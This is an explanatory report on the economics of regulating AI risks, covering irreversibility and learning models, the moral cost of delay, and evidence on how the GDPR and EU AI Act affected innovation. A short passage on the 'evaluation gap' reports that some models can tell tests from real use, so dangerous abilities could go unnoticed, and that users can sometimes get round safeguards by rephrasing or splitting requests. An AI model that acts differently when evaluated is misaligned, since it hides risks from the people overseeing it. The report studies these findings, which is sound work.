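Acemoglu and Lensman apply the idea of irreversibility to AI. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some sectors won't be able to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so the best plan is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add the others gradually. The planner in the model is risk-neutral, which means that only average outcomes matter, so irreversibility alone is enough to justify the caution.

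In their numerical example, the chance that the technology is disastrous starts at 20 percent, and any disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. It would cause damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors that had adopted the technology would be unable to switch back. Twenty years without a disaster lower the estimated chance of one to about 8 percent, and forty lower it to about 3 percent. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent.

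If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years. This is partly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a short delay gives up a smaller part of the total. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

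The 40-year figure depends on guesses about damage and reversibility that nobody has measured, and Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution about their conclusions, so it isn't a recommended timetable. The order of adoption is more useful. They find that a government can improve on having no rules by letting low-damage sectors choose freely and keeping high-damage sectors out until the risk looks small enough. They see this as support for regulation like the EU's, which sorts AI by use. It also supports tiers based on damage and reversibility, because a harm's expected date doesn't determine which sectors should wait.

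### When only use reveals the harm

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and thinks the assumption is wrong for many AI harms. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a plain-language account of the work, gives the examples of misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers. Researchers can measure in a laboratory how well a chatbot writes essays, but not whether students who use chatbots will still learn to write.

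If people can learn about a technology's risks only by using it, restricting it delays the decision without improving it. In the two-period model, with u at 0.8, permitting the technology now is worth 10 + 95 − 40 = 65. Restricting it for one period and then permitting it is worth 55, because the government loses the first period's benefit of 10 and then faces the same risk, knowing no more than before. Never permitting it is worth zero. Permitting it now is therefore best, although restricting it was best with the same numbers when knowledge arrived without use. A permanent ban is better than permission only if the chance of harm is above about 12 percent.

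Gans goes further and shows that it can make sense to adopt a technology that is expected to do more harm than good at first. Suppose it brings a benefit of 10 per period but has a 15 percent chance of causing damage of 100. The expected loss in the first period is 5. But full use reveals whether the technology is harmful, and the 85 percent chance of another 10 in the second period adds an expected 8.5. The expected total is a gain of 3.5, as long as the government can withdraw the technology if it proves harmful.

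The table shows how the chance to learn changes the best level of early adoption in Gans's model. An optimist is someone who would adopt the technology even without learning more, and a pessimist is someone who would not.

| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Faster | Slower for an optimist; faster for a pessimist, if learning could change the decision |
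| In the laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimist; no change for a pessimist |

A limited trial is a compromise. Suppose a tenth of the population uses the technology for one period, long enough to reveal whether it is harmful. The trial brings a benefit of 1 and an average permanent harm of 4. If the technology is safe, everyone can then use it, though there is a 10 percent chance that the restriction on the other nine-tenths stays. The total value is about 83, well above the 65 from permitting the technology for everyone.

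But a small trial may miss a harm. Gans assumes that the chance of detecting a harm equals the share of people who use the technology, so a trial with a tenth of the population would miss a harmful technology 90 percent of the time. If the trial found no harm, the estimated chance of harm would fall only from 5 to about 4.5 percent. Trials can find frequent harms but often miss rare ones. A few thousand applications per job could expose a biased hiring tool, but a year without a catastrophe among a million users is little evidence against one that might happen once in a decade.

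Learning from use is also the wrong method if the harm would be enormous. If H is 10,000 instead of 1,000, the average permanent harm is 400, far more than the 105 that society would lose by banning the technology forever. Laboratory tests, even if imperfect, are the only acceptable way to find out whether a model can help terrorists make a pathogen.

### The moral cost of delay

B and V may include lives as well as revenue. If AI helps find a treatment a year sooner, people live who would otherwise have died. Nick Bostrom made an extreme version of this argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Advanced technology could eventually let people settle other star systems and support a vast number of worthwhile lives, so each year of delay wastes stellar energy that could have supported some of them. For a utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible and counts future people equally,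 the loss is enormous.

Bostrom nevertheless concludes that such a utilitarian should put safety before speed. The opportunity would last for billions of years, so a one-year delay loses only about a billionth of it, while extinction loses all of it. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so on this reasoning, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

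People who reject the idea that possible future people count equally can't use that calculation. If only people alive today matter, speed becomes more important, as Bostrom accepts, because many of them will die before a delayed technology arrives. But safety still matters considerably. About 60 million people die each year, and extinction would kill about 8 billion. If an advanced AI would prevent a tenth of annual deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to 6 million more deaths. The delay would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. If the AI would prevent every death, the threshold would be 0.75 points.

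These calculations assume that the delay makes the technology safer. It might, if researchers use the time to develop better tests. But the risk might rise if careful companies stop while careless ones continue, or if a pandemic occurs that better AI would have prevented.

Bostrom's argument also does not support a permanent ban on technologies that humanity would need to reach that future, because such a ban could lose nearly all of it, while a temporary restriction loses only a tiny part. Someone who accepts the argument should worry about s as well as p and u.

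### Acting on incomplete evidence

Bengio and colleagues call the problem of timing an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures. Waiting for conclusive evidence may expose society to serious harm. In their review, Bengio and colleagues don't recommend specific policies or say which mistake is worse.

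The evidence on AI risks is uneven. There is now robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media and of cybersecurity vulnerabilities. For risks that depend on future capabilities, researchers rely on modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory. Even well-documented harms can be hard to measure. Scams and fake intimate images made with AI are common, but there is little systematic data on how many people they affect.

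The review shows how quickly evidence ages. It covers research published before December 2025 and reports that AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By May 2026, METR estimated that a newer model could succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person just over three hours.

Laboratory tests have also become a less reliable way to learn about AI risks. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. More models can now distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. In the two-period decision model, a government that waits one period may therefore still not learn the truth about the risk.

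In 2025 several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This was a form of weak precaution, since the companies acted before they had proof of danger but still released the models without waiting for proof of safety. The approach makes sense if the safeguards work and hinder ordinary users little. Bengio and colleagues report that such safeguards are improving, but that users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

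Governments can also seek better evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of points on which AI researchers from around the world agree, recommends reporting systems through which developers of the most advanced models would generate evidence about shared risks. A reporting duty lets people keep using the technology, which preserves most of B, and it may reveal a harm while u is still low. It works only if companies report honestly and enough staff are available to read the reports.

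Preparation can reduce u directly. Gans suggests keeping a digital library of historical records with timestamps that nobody can alter. If someone later faked a recording of a past event, its lack of an old timestamp would give people a reason to doubt it. The library would restrict no one, and it would be worth building even if nobody knew when convincing forgeries of history would become common.

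### What a time tier adds to the model

A time tier adds the timing of harm to the two-period model. Suppose a technology would do no harm until the third period, but everyone still learns after the first whether it is harmful. The government can then permit it at the start and stop it in time if it proves harmful. The left side of the comparison falls to zero, so permitting is better however large H is. This is the strongest argument for leaving a long-term risk to researchers, but it requires that the warning come before the harm and that somebody can still withdraw the technology. Open-weight models fail the second condition because nobody can withdraw them once they are released.

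Distance in time can also matter because economists usually give later harms less weight. At 4 percent a year, the rate in Acemoglu and Lensman's example, a harm of 1,000 counts as about 676 if it comes in ten years and 456 if it comes in twenty. With u at 0.8 and s at 0.1, the average permanent harm falls from 40 to 27 at ten years and 18 at twenty. The loss from restricting is still 19.5, so the government should restrict if the harm is ten years away and permit if it is twenty. Discounting is standard for money but controversial for lives. In Bostrom's argument, a death in 2046 counts as much as one today, so distance alone changes nothing.

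A risk's tier gives no information about p, H, u or s, or about whether people can learn without using the technology. Campaign deepfakes and biased hiring tools, for example, are both immediate risks, but they differ in u and s. If a fake recording changes the result of an election, the winner may hold office for years, so u is high. A rule that applies only in the month before a vote lapses on polling day, so s is close to zero. An employer that discovers bias in its hiring tool can repair some of the harm by reconsidering the rejected applicants, while a ban on such tools might last for decades. An early restriction is therefore easier to justify for deepfakes than for hiring tools, although the harm from hiring tools is better documented.

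## How rules can slow useful innovation

Rules rarely stop a technology outright, and more often make products more expensive, slower to arrive or less ambitious. Most of the evidence on these effects comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. The EU passed it in April 2016, and it became enforceable on May 25, 2018. It covers companies anywhere in the world that target people in the EU, and fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

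### How a rule slows a product

Compliance takes staff and money away from development. *The impact of the EU General data protection regulation on product innovation* (Blind, Niebel and Rammer, 2023) cites a 2020 survey of German companies in information technology and other knowledge-intensive services. Because of the GDPR, 68 percent of the companies had to put in more effort and 51 percent hired outside consultants. But 36 percent said the resulting review had improved their IT routines, so some of the diverted work was useful.

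Approval procedures delay new products. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a 2026 review, explains that a patent's term starts when the inventor files the application, so a longer safety assessment leaves fewer years of protected sales. If a device has a 20-year patent and needs eight years to reach the market, two more years of assessment cut its protected sales from twelve years to ten. AI companies rely less on patents, but their products become outdated faster. A six-month review would take up at least half the commercial life of a model that competitors overtake within a year.

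Some compliance costs are the same whatever a company's size, so they take a larger share of a small company's revenue. A €100,000 audit is 10 percent of revenue for a company with €1 million in sales and 0.01 percent for one with €1 billion. *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024) reports that Facebook recruited about 1,000 engineers, managers, lawyers and other staff in response to the GDPR. A start-up can't hire on that scale, and if enough small rivals give up, the rule strengthens companies that were already dominant.

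A company can also keep a product off a market because it fears a fine. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the GDPR's new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed any developers who had left the business.

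Regulators can also withhold a product, as Italy did when it temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023. The loss from such a ban depends on how long it lasts and how easily people can find a substitute. A programmer who can quickly switch to another assistant loses little, but a small company that built its service on the banned model may lose all its income until the ban ends.

Regulatory uncertainty is doubt about what a rule will require, when it will apply or how authorities will enforce it. It can delay a project even when the expected burden is bearable. For example, a vendor might consider spending €10 million on a hiring tool that will return €16 million if regulators class it as low-risk and €6 million if they class it as high-risk, with equal odds. Building it now gains €1 million on average. Waiting a year for the classification lets the vendor drop the tool if it is high-risk, which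 raises the average gain to €3 million, so the vendor will probably wait. If the law clearly left every such tool with a return of €11 million, the vendor would build it at once, although the average burden would be the same.

### How a rule can help

Rules can also speed up innovation by making buyers more willing to try a product. An employer who can't tell a fair hiring tool from a biased one has little reason to pay extra for the fair one. A trustworthy certificate lets the better vendor charge more, which rewards work on fairness. Common standards also let a vendor build and test one version for the whole EU instead of checking 27 sets of national rules.

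*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) uses aviation as its example. In 1959, about one flight in 25,000 in the United States and Canada ended in a fatal crash. In recent years, the figure for the US and EU has been about one in 29 million. Safety rules surely contributed to this improvement, but so did better engines, navigation and training, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

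A lack of rules can also hold companies back. Participants interviewed for *Stuck in translation*, a study of digital health, named both the absence of relevant regulation and the complexity of existing regulation as major obstacles. Large drug companies, which are used to strict approval procedures, hesitated to enter a field where nobody could tell them what was allowed.

The GDPR also moved some research towards safer handling of data. Frey and Presidente found that technology companies patented more in fields related to the regulation. This is innovation, though some of it only helped companies comply with the GDPR.

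### What counts as innovation?

Nobody can measure innovation directly, so researchers use substitutes, and each one misses something.

| Measure | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Patents | Inventions that companies keep secret; whether anyone uses the patented ones |
| Research spending | Whether the research led to anything; how much of it was compliance work |
| Venture capital | Projects inside established companies; whether the funded ventures succeed |
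| Product launches | Quality, since a copy counts as much as a breakthrough |
| Sales of new products | Free products; effects on people who aren't customers |

Research spending can even rise because a rule is costly. Frey and Presidente found that companies dependent on European digital suppliers spent more on research after the GDPR while their profits fell. Whether the law appears to have helped these companies therefore depends on whether it is judged by research spending or by profits.

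The number of launches has become especially hard to interpret. The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, reports that the number of new apps submitted to Apple's store rose 24 percent in 2025, and that new apps doubled in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. It attributes the growth to AI. If AI lets one person publish 50 near-identical apps, the number of launches rises sharply even though users gain almost nothing.

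Even with a good measure, researchers need a comparison group, which is hard to find for a law with worldwide reach. *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023) lists this among the main difficulties in studying the GDPR. Most of the economic research it reviews finds harm to companies, and some finds measurable improvements in privacy.

### The apps that disappeared

Janßen and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps on the Google Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but 600,000 left in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. Roughly a third of all apps disappeared around that time, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2 percent afterwards.

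The evidence that the GDPR drove apps off the market is weak. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) point out that Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical requirements, then removed outdated apps on a scale it had never attempted. More than 116,000 disappeared on a single day, over a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store saw no similar drop. Its total fell from 2.03 million to 1.96 million, in line with a decline that had begun in 2016.

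Janßen and colleagues considered Google's own policies but thought they came too early or too late to explain the spike. Their comparison by country gives the GDPR explanation little support. In the following year, 42.1 percent of apps from EU developers left, while the share in six countries outside the EU ranged from 37.7 to 50 percent. The law may have affected developers everywhere, but a worldwide clean-up by Google would produce the same pattern.

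The fall in new apps is stronger evidence because the number of new apps in Apple's store also dropped by about half, which a change at Google can't explain. But the decline began before the law took effect, so developers may have been anticipating the law, or the whole app market may have been maturing.

New apps also matter more to users than the ones that left. The departed apps accounted for only about 3.3 percent of usage. But developers can't easily predict which apps will succeed, so a fall in launches means fewer successful apps as well as fewer failures. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent.

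To estimate the long-term cost, Janßen and colleagues removed 47.2 percent of apps at random from a model of the market. Consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay, fell by about 32 percent. The loss was 17.5 percent when they assumed that developers can partly predict success, and about 13 percent when they assumed instead that apps are much closer substitutes for each other. In all three cases they attributed the whole fall in entry to the GDPR, so the figures are better read as upper estimates.

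### Venture investment

Venture capital funds young companies that may not have a product yet, so a drop in it can reveal losses that a count of existing products misses. In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018) compared the change in EU deals with the change in American ones. Their first version used data from July 2017 to September 2018, which ended only about four months after the law took effect. In that version, they found 17.6 percent fewer deals a week and a 39.6 percent fall in the average amount raised.

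The published version covers January 2014 to April 2019. *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, reports that monthly deals fell by 26.1 percent relative to the US. The fall was about 31 percent for ventures that depend more on data and 30.3 percent for those up to three years old. It was larger in the first six months than in the next six.

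A relative fall in deals can overstate the loss to the world. If the EU and the US each have 100 deals and ten move from the EU to the US, the EU has 90 and the US has 110. The EU's deals have fallen by 18 percent relative to the US's, but the total hasn't changed. Jia and colleagues also compared the EU with the rest of the world, leaving out the US, and got similar results, so deals moving to the US probably don't explain the whole fall.

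In a follow-up, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) checked whether the fall was concentrated where the law should matter most. They compared industries that handle a lot of data with industries that handle less, in both Europe and the US. In the data-heavy European industries, funding rounds with American investors and no EU investors fell by 19.2 percent in relative terms. American investors also became less likely to lead a round, which may matter beyond the money because the lead investor usually evaluates the company and organises the financing.

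These results are more convincing than the app departures because they include comparison groups and funding fell most where expected. But they measure funding and don't show how many of the missing ventures would have made anything useful.

### How an 8 percent loss became 2.1 percent

*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, a January 2022 working paper by Chen, Frey and Presidente, is widely quoted for its finding that the GDPR cut profits by 8 percent and sales by 2 percent. It covers patent-holding companies in 61 countries and compares those in industries that sell a lot to the EU with those in industries that sell little. Small technology companies lost almost twice the average share of profits, while large ones showed no significant loss.

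The published version, by two of the same economists, is much more cautious. Frey and Presidente dropped EU companies from the main sample, counted only sales to consumers as exposure, and adjusted for changes in European demand. That left 276,638 companies in 31 countries. They found no statistically significant effect on average profits or sales. Among technology companies with more exposure to EU consumers, profits fell by 2.1 percent and sales didn't change.

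The revised estimate of the average effect ranges from a fall in profits of about 7 percent to a rise of about 5 percent, so it doesn't show that the effect was zero. For technology companies, the fall appeared in 2017, as they prepared for the law, and was no longer detectable from 2019. One-off compliance costs would produce this pattern, but there are also less data for 2019, which could make a fall harder to detect. Frey and Presidente say they don't necessarily interpret the link between the law and profits as causal. They found some signs of a heavier burden on small companies, though the result depended on how they measured size.

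*Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, 2026), a Brookings Institution commentary, still cites the 8 percent and 2 percent figures from the 61-country version, two years after the revised paper appeared.

### Fewer new products, more improved ones

A rule can change the type of innovation without changing the amount. Blind and colleagues used yearly survey data on 6,190 German companies from 2011 to 2020. They compared companies that said data-protection rules had affected their innovation with similar companies that said the rules hadn't.

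The overall share of sales from new products didn't change significantly. The share from "incremental" products rose by 1.8 percentage points, and the share from "radical" ones fell by 0.9 points. That fall is large because radical products brought in only about 2 percent of the affected companies' sales. Among companies less than 16 years old, the radical share fell by 3 points.

A "radical" product is one that no competitor has yet offered in the company's market, while an "incremental" one is new only to the company. A German firm's product can therefore count as radical if the firm is the first to bring an American idea to its local customers. The shift from radical to incremental products means that companies are catching up with competitors instead of being first in their market, which may or may not mean fewer breakthroughs.

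The comparison also relies on managers' reports. A manager whose new product failed might blame the GDPR, which would make the law look worse than it was. But about 4 percent of companies said the rules had helped them innovate, and in this group total sales of new products rose by 3.9 points.

### The first device of its kind

Delay is easier to measure for medical devices, because regulators record how long approval takes. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* describes a study by Stern, who found that the first device of a new kind takes about 34 percent longer to approve than the second, or about 16 months if the second takes 12.

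The first device of its kind faces longer delays than later ones, partly because regulators have not yet published what they expect. Once they have assessed one device, they can publish guidance for later applicants. Competitors then benefit from the pioneer's review without the same delay, which gives companies a reason to let someone else go first. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen report that the delays shrink when regulators issue objective guidance.

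Some of the four extra months are justified, because nobody has used the new kind of device before and regulators need to examine it more closely. The avoidable delay is the time companies and officials spend working out which tests to run. This is a reason to publish test methods for AI early, even for products that regulators still intend to examine closely.

### Is uncertainty worse than regulation?

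Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen argue that the evidence on regulation is mixed, but that research consistently finds that uncertainty discourages investment and innovation, especially in smaller companies. They draw on studies of medical devices, nanomedicine and corporate investment. The direction of this effect is plausible, and the hiring-tool example above shows why a sensible company might wait.

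The comparison with regulation itself is much less well supported. The article is a commentary, not a systematic review, and it cites no study that measures both effects together. One of its examples concerns uncertainty about monetary policy, not about product rules. An effect can also be consistent but small. And regulation can stop a product without creating any uncertainty, as a clear ban does.

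Jia and colleagues name unclear enforcement and higher costs as possible reasons for the fall in venture deals after the GDPR, but the evidence doesn't settle which mattered more. If uncertainty were the main cause, deals would probably have fallen sharply between 2016 and 2018, when companies knew the law was coming but not how authorities would apply it. Yet *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, the published venture study, reports considerably smaller effects in those two years than after the rollout, which suggests that compliance costs mattered more. But online searches for "GDPR" jumped only in the quarter when it took effect, so many investors may not have been thinking about it before then.

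Legal uncertainty doesn't always fade with time, either. Bitkom (2026), Germany's digital industry association, reports that in 2025, after seven years of enforcement, 72 percent of companies agreed that Germany takes data protection too far. It says many still find the framework legally uncertain. However, Bitkom's members would benefit from looser rules, and an opinion survey doesn't measure how many products were lost.

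Uncertainty probably adds to the burden of a rule, but the claim that it does more damage than the rule itself remains unproven.

### Tiers that keep moving

A risk tier can leave companies unsure whether it covers their products or when its duties will start. Both problems have affected the EU's high-risk tier. Researchers couldn't classify some companies' products, and lawmakers postponed the duties by 16 months for uses such as hiring.

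Postponing a rule's deadline saves money for companies that haven't prepared, but it penalises those that have. Suppose one vendor of hiring software employs three compliance specialists at €80,000 a year each to be ready for the original date, while another hires nobody. If the deadline is then delayed by 16 months, the first vendor has spent €320,000 earlier than it needed to, and it may put off preparing for the next deadline. The delay could still be the better choice while the technical standards are missing.

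Advance notice helps only if companies use it. The GDPR gave companies two years to prepare. In late 2017, according to a survey that Blind and colleagues cite, just 37 percent of German companies in knowledge-intensive services aimed to comply fully by the following May, and 21 percent didn't expect to deal with the law at all by then.

If tiers based on time horizons carried duties, companies would find them even harder to plan for, because a product could enter the "near-term" tier when a panel of experts changed its mind. Lawmakers can use forecasts when they draft a rule, then attach the duties to something a company can check for itself.

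### When less innovation is a good result

A rule can slow innovation without slowing beneficial innovation. A fall in output is a social loss only if the lost products were worth more than the harm the rule prevented. The calculation should also include the cost of compliance for the products that remain.

Eguiluz and colleagues try to resolve this by defining innovation as responsible innovation, so a product that systematically violates people's rights doesn't count. The definition is a useful reminder that novelty has no value of its own. But it doesn't help assess a particular rule, because a badly designed rule can also block responsible products.

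The app study shows how hard the calculation is in practice. Among apps that asked for at least one privacy-sensitive permission, such as access to contacts or location, 29.7 percent left within a quarter of the GDPR taking effect, compared with 15.6 percent of other apps. So the apps that disappeared were disproportionately intrusive, whether the law or Google removed them.

Janßen and colleagues looked for evidence in users' behaviour that they valued the extra privacy and found none. Apps that asked for sensitive permissions were, if anything, more popular. Users may not care about privacy, but it may also be that few of them read permission requests, or that some apps need sensitive permissions to work well, as a map app needs its user's location. The estimated loss therefore leaves out the benefit of privacy, and the size of that benefit is unknown.

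These missing values can determine whether a rule does more good than harm, as a made-up example shows. Suppose ten hiring tools are about to launch when a new rule requires each to pass a bias audit before it can be sold. One fails, which spares applicants €20 million in harm. Three fair tools never launch because their makers can't afford the audit, and each would have been worth €5 million to employers and applicants. If the audits of the other seven tools cost €500,000 each, the rule costs €18.5 million in total, slightly less than the harm it prevents. If they cost €1 million each, the rule costs €22 million and does more harm than good. Launches fall by 40 percent in both cases, so counting them would not reveal the difference.

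## What has been measured about the EU AI Act and innovation

Hardly any company has had to comply with the AI Act's high-risk duties yet, because those duties start in December 2027 at the earliest. Researchers have therefore looked mostly at what companies and investors did after April 2021, when the European Commission proposed the law. Their studies can detect reactions to an expected law, but not the effects of complying with it.

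While the Act was still a proposal, Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* also forecast that AI investment would fall by almost 20 percent and that a small or mid-sized business deploying a high-risk system would face compliance costs of up to €400,000. Businesses haven't had to pay those costs yet, so nobody has been able to test the forecast.

### Patents before and after the proposal

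The largest study so far suggests the opposite. *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026), a discussion paper from the London School of Economics, used a database of 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office to examine patenting around three EU packages: the GDPR, the Green Deal on climate, and the AI Act. For the AI Act, it took about 102,000 applications in core AI fields such as machine learning and compared the yearly average for 2016 to 2020 with the figure for 2021.

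| Applicants from | Growth in core AI patents | Growth in the "high quality" subset |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 97.9% | 126.7% |
| US | 78.6% | 104.9% |
| Rest of the world | 102.3% | Not given |

In the abstract, they conclude that the three packages did not suppress innovation and that, combined with industrial policy, they "fostered innovation growth". The study's design supports a much weaker conclusion about the AI Act, because the data end in 2021 and the Commission published its draft almost a third of the way through that year. Most inventions patented in the remaining months probably came from research that was already under way.

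The growth figures also compare a single year with the average of the five years before it, so any field that was already growing will show a large jump. If AI patents had grown by a steady 28 percent a year since 2016, the 2021 figure would be about 97 percent above the earlier average. At a steady 23 percent, it would be about 78 percent above. These are almost exactly the EU and US results, respectively, so the EU's lead could mean that its AI patenting had been growing faster for years.

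As a check, Tomić and Dragičević ran a test as if each package had arrived three years earlier, and they report that anticipation of the AI Act was already visible. They think companies were responding to earlier policy papers, such as the EU's 2018 AI strategy. But an AI boom unrelated to policy would look the same, and officials may have written more papers about AI because AI was booming.

By their own rule, a region that grows more slowly than its comparators may be suffering from regulation. The EU grew faster than the US but slightly more slowly than the rest of the world, so the result also depends on the choice of comparison. In a separate comparison that favours their conclusion, AI patents grew by 87 percent in the EU and 51 percent in the UK, which left the EU in 2020. But Brexit changed trade, migration and research funding as well as the laws that British companies could expect.

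The "high quality" subset contains patents with applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three. This definition favours Europe, where a team spread over Aachen, Maastricht and Liège spans three countries, while a team spread over Boston, Austin and Seattle spans only one. Measuring growth rather than totals removes some of this bias, but cross-border teamwork is still a doubtful measure of an invention's quality.

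Subsidies are another complication. Tomić and Dragičević link the AI Act with the EU's €43 billion Chips Act for semiconductors and about €15.3 billion from its Horizon Europe research programme. They acknowledge that they could not separate the effects of regulation and funding, which rose together with a correlation above 0.95, and they attribute the AI results to the combined package. Even that attribution is generous, because the Chips Act became law in September 2023 and can hardly have raised patenting in 2021.

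The patent figures are evidence against the strong claim that merely proposing an AI law would make European AI research collapse, but they don't show that the Act helped.

### A synthetic EU

A better comparison would be with an EU that never proposed the law. Tomić and Dragičević used a method called synthetic control to estimate how that EU would have done. They mixed other countries in the proportions that best reproduced the EU's record before 2021, then treated any later gap between the real EU and the mixture as the effect of the law. For AI patents, the mixture was about 50 percent US, 22 percent UK, 19 percent South Korea and 10 percent Switzerland.

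In 2021 the EU's AI share was 3.8 percentage points above that of the mixture. To test whether such a gap was unusual, the exercise was repeated for each of 11 other countries, as if that country had proposed the law. The EU's result ranked 7th of the 12 (p = 7/12 = 0.58), so the gap could easily have arisen by chance.

With only 12 results to rank, the lowest possible p-value is 1/12, or about 0.08, so the test could not have reached the usual 5 percent threshold even if the EU had been the most extreme case. Tomić and Dragičević say that a single year of data rules out stronger claims, and they don't rely on this test alone.

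More years of data would help, but comparisons between EU and foreign developers could still miss the Act's effect. Like the GDPR, the Act reaches foreign companies, so an American developer may change its plans too. If the law slowed German and American developers equally, a comparison between them would show no effect. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* describes a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that cite the Act in their disclosures have their headquarters outside the EU, most often in the United States.

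### How much of the research gap comes from regulation?

Tomić and Dragičević also looked at spending on research and development as a share of GDP, or research intensity, which averaged 2.22 percent in the EU from 2021 to 2023 and 3.55 percent in the US. They used data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023 to estimate how much of the EU-US gap each of six factors could explain. Regulatory stringency explained 1.7 percent of the gap, with a confidence interval from −4.0 to 9.7 percent.

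The estimates for the six factors add up to about 155 percent because the factors overlap, so the 1.7 percent figure isn't a share of a total. The stringency measure is the OECD's index of product market regulation, which covers general barriers to competition such as licensing rules. It doesn't measure the AI Act, and the data end the year before lawmakers adopted the Act.

The largest contributions came from fragmented capital markets (51 percent), the mix of industries (48 percent) and public research spending (34 percent). Public research is itself part of total research spending, so some of its contribution is automatic. The industry mix raises a bigger question, because regulation may influence which industries a country has. If strict rules drove software companies away and left the carmakers, the calculation would attribute the lost research to the mix of industries rather than to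 regulation.

In the European Central Bank working paper *Why is Europe lagging behind in high tech sectors?*, Bothner, Lopez-Garcia and colleagues studied that influence directly. They start with the cost of failure. If closing a failed project costs €1 million in severance pay, a parts manufacturer that closes one project in ten pays €1 million for every ten it starts, while a high-tech company that closes eight in ten pays €8 million. The same dismissal rule therefore discourages the high-tech company far more.

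The study used data on 25 EU countries, mostly from 2004 to 2019, and compared each sector's share of national investment with three measures of institutions and regulation. It then estimated how much the share would rise if every country matched the best in the EU on those measures.

| What improves | High-tech share (15.1% in 2021) | AI-intensive share (about 28.5% in 2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of government | +4.6 points | +7.6 points |
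| Looser dismissal rules | +7.6 points | +2.1 points (not significant) |
| Ease of starting a business | +7.9 points | +7.0 points |

The largest high-tech estimate equals about half the existing share and would close almost half the gap with the US. But a share can rise without any new high-tech investment. If a country keeps investing €15 billion in high-tech while its other investment falls from €85 billion to €50 billion, the high-tech share rises from 15 to 23 percent.

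Causation could also run the other way, because a country with a thriving technology industry may find it easier to pay for good government. Bothner and colleagues therefore used only the differences in quality of government that a country's legal tradition predicts, such as French civil law or socialist law. These traditions predate today's investments, so the investments can't have caused them. The approach still fails if legal tradition affects investment other than through quality of government. Ten of the countries have a socialist legal tradition, and socialism also shaped their wealth and their factories. When the researchers controlled for income and corporate tax, the high-tech estimates mostly held up, but the link between quality of government and AI-intensive investment was no longer statistically significant.

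The "AI-intensive" sectors include finance, law and accounting, so a bank's new office building counts towards the total. Bothner and colleagues found no clear sign that better institutions increased research spending more in AI-intensive sectors than in others.

The ECB study does not evaluate the AI Act. A country could reach the top of two of the study's three measures by fighting corruption and simplifying company registration, without any change to the Act. The Act also applies across the EU, so differences between member states in 2019 contain no information about it. The ECB results do suggest that regulation in general may matter more than the 1.7 percent figure indicates, because some of its effect may work through the industry mix. The two papers disagree less than they appear to from their headline numbers, since one holds the industry mix constant and the other tries to explain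 it.

### Investors and device makers after April 2021

Investors can react to a law years before companies have to comply with it. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, is an event study of the Commission's proposal. In this kind of study, researchers estimate how a share price would normally have moved around the date of the news and treat the difference from its actual movement as the reaction. If a share that usually follows the market rises 3 percent while the market rises 1 percent, the reaction is 2 percentage points.

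Companies that combined a deeper presence in the EU with faster AI hiring had higher returns around the announcement. The IMF paper attributes this to "jurisdictional capital", meaning experience with EU regulation that helps a company handle the new rules. The effect was stronger for high-risk AI and for companies that had dealt with similar rules before. Company size, foreign exposure and lobbying did not explain the effect.

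This is good evidence that investors expected the Act to affect some companies differently, but a higher share price doesn't mean more innovation. Suppose an established company makes a profit of €100 million in the EU and a small rival makes €20 million. Compliance costs each €5 million. The rival leaves, and the established company picks up €15 million of the rival's profit, so its own profit rises to €110 million after compliance costs. Its shares should go up, although customers now have one fewer supplier.

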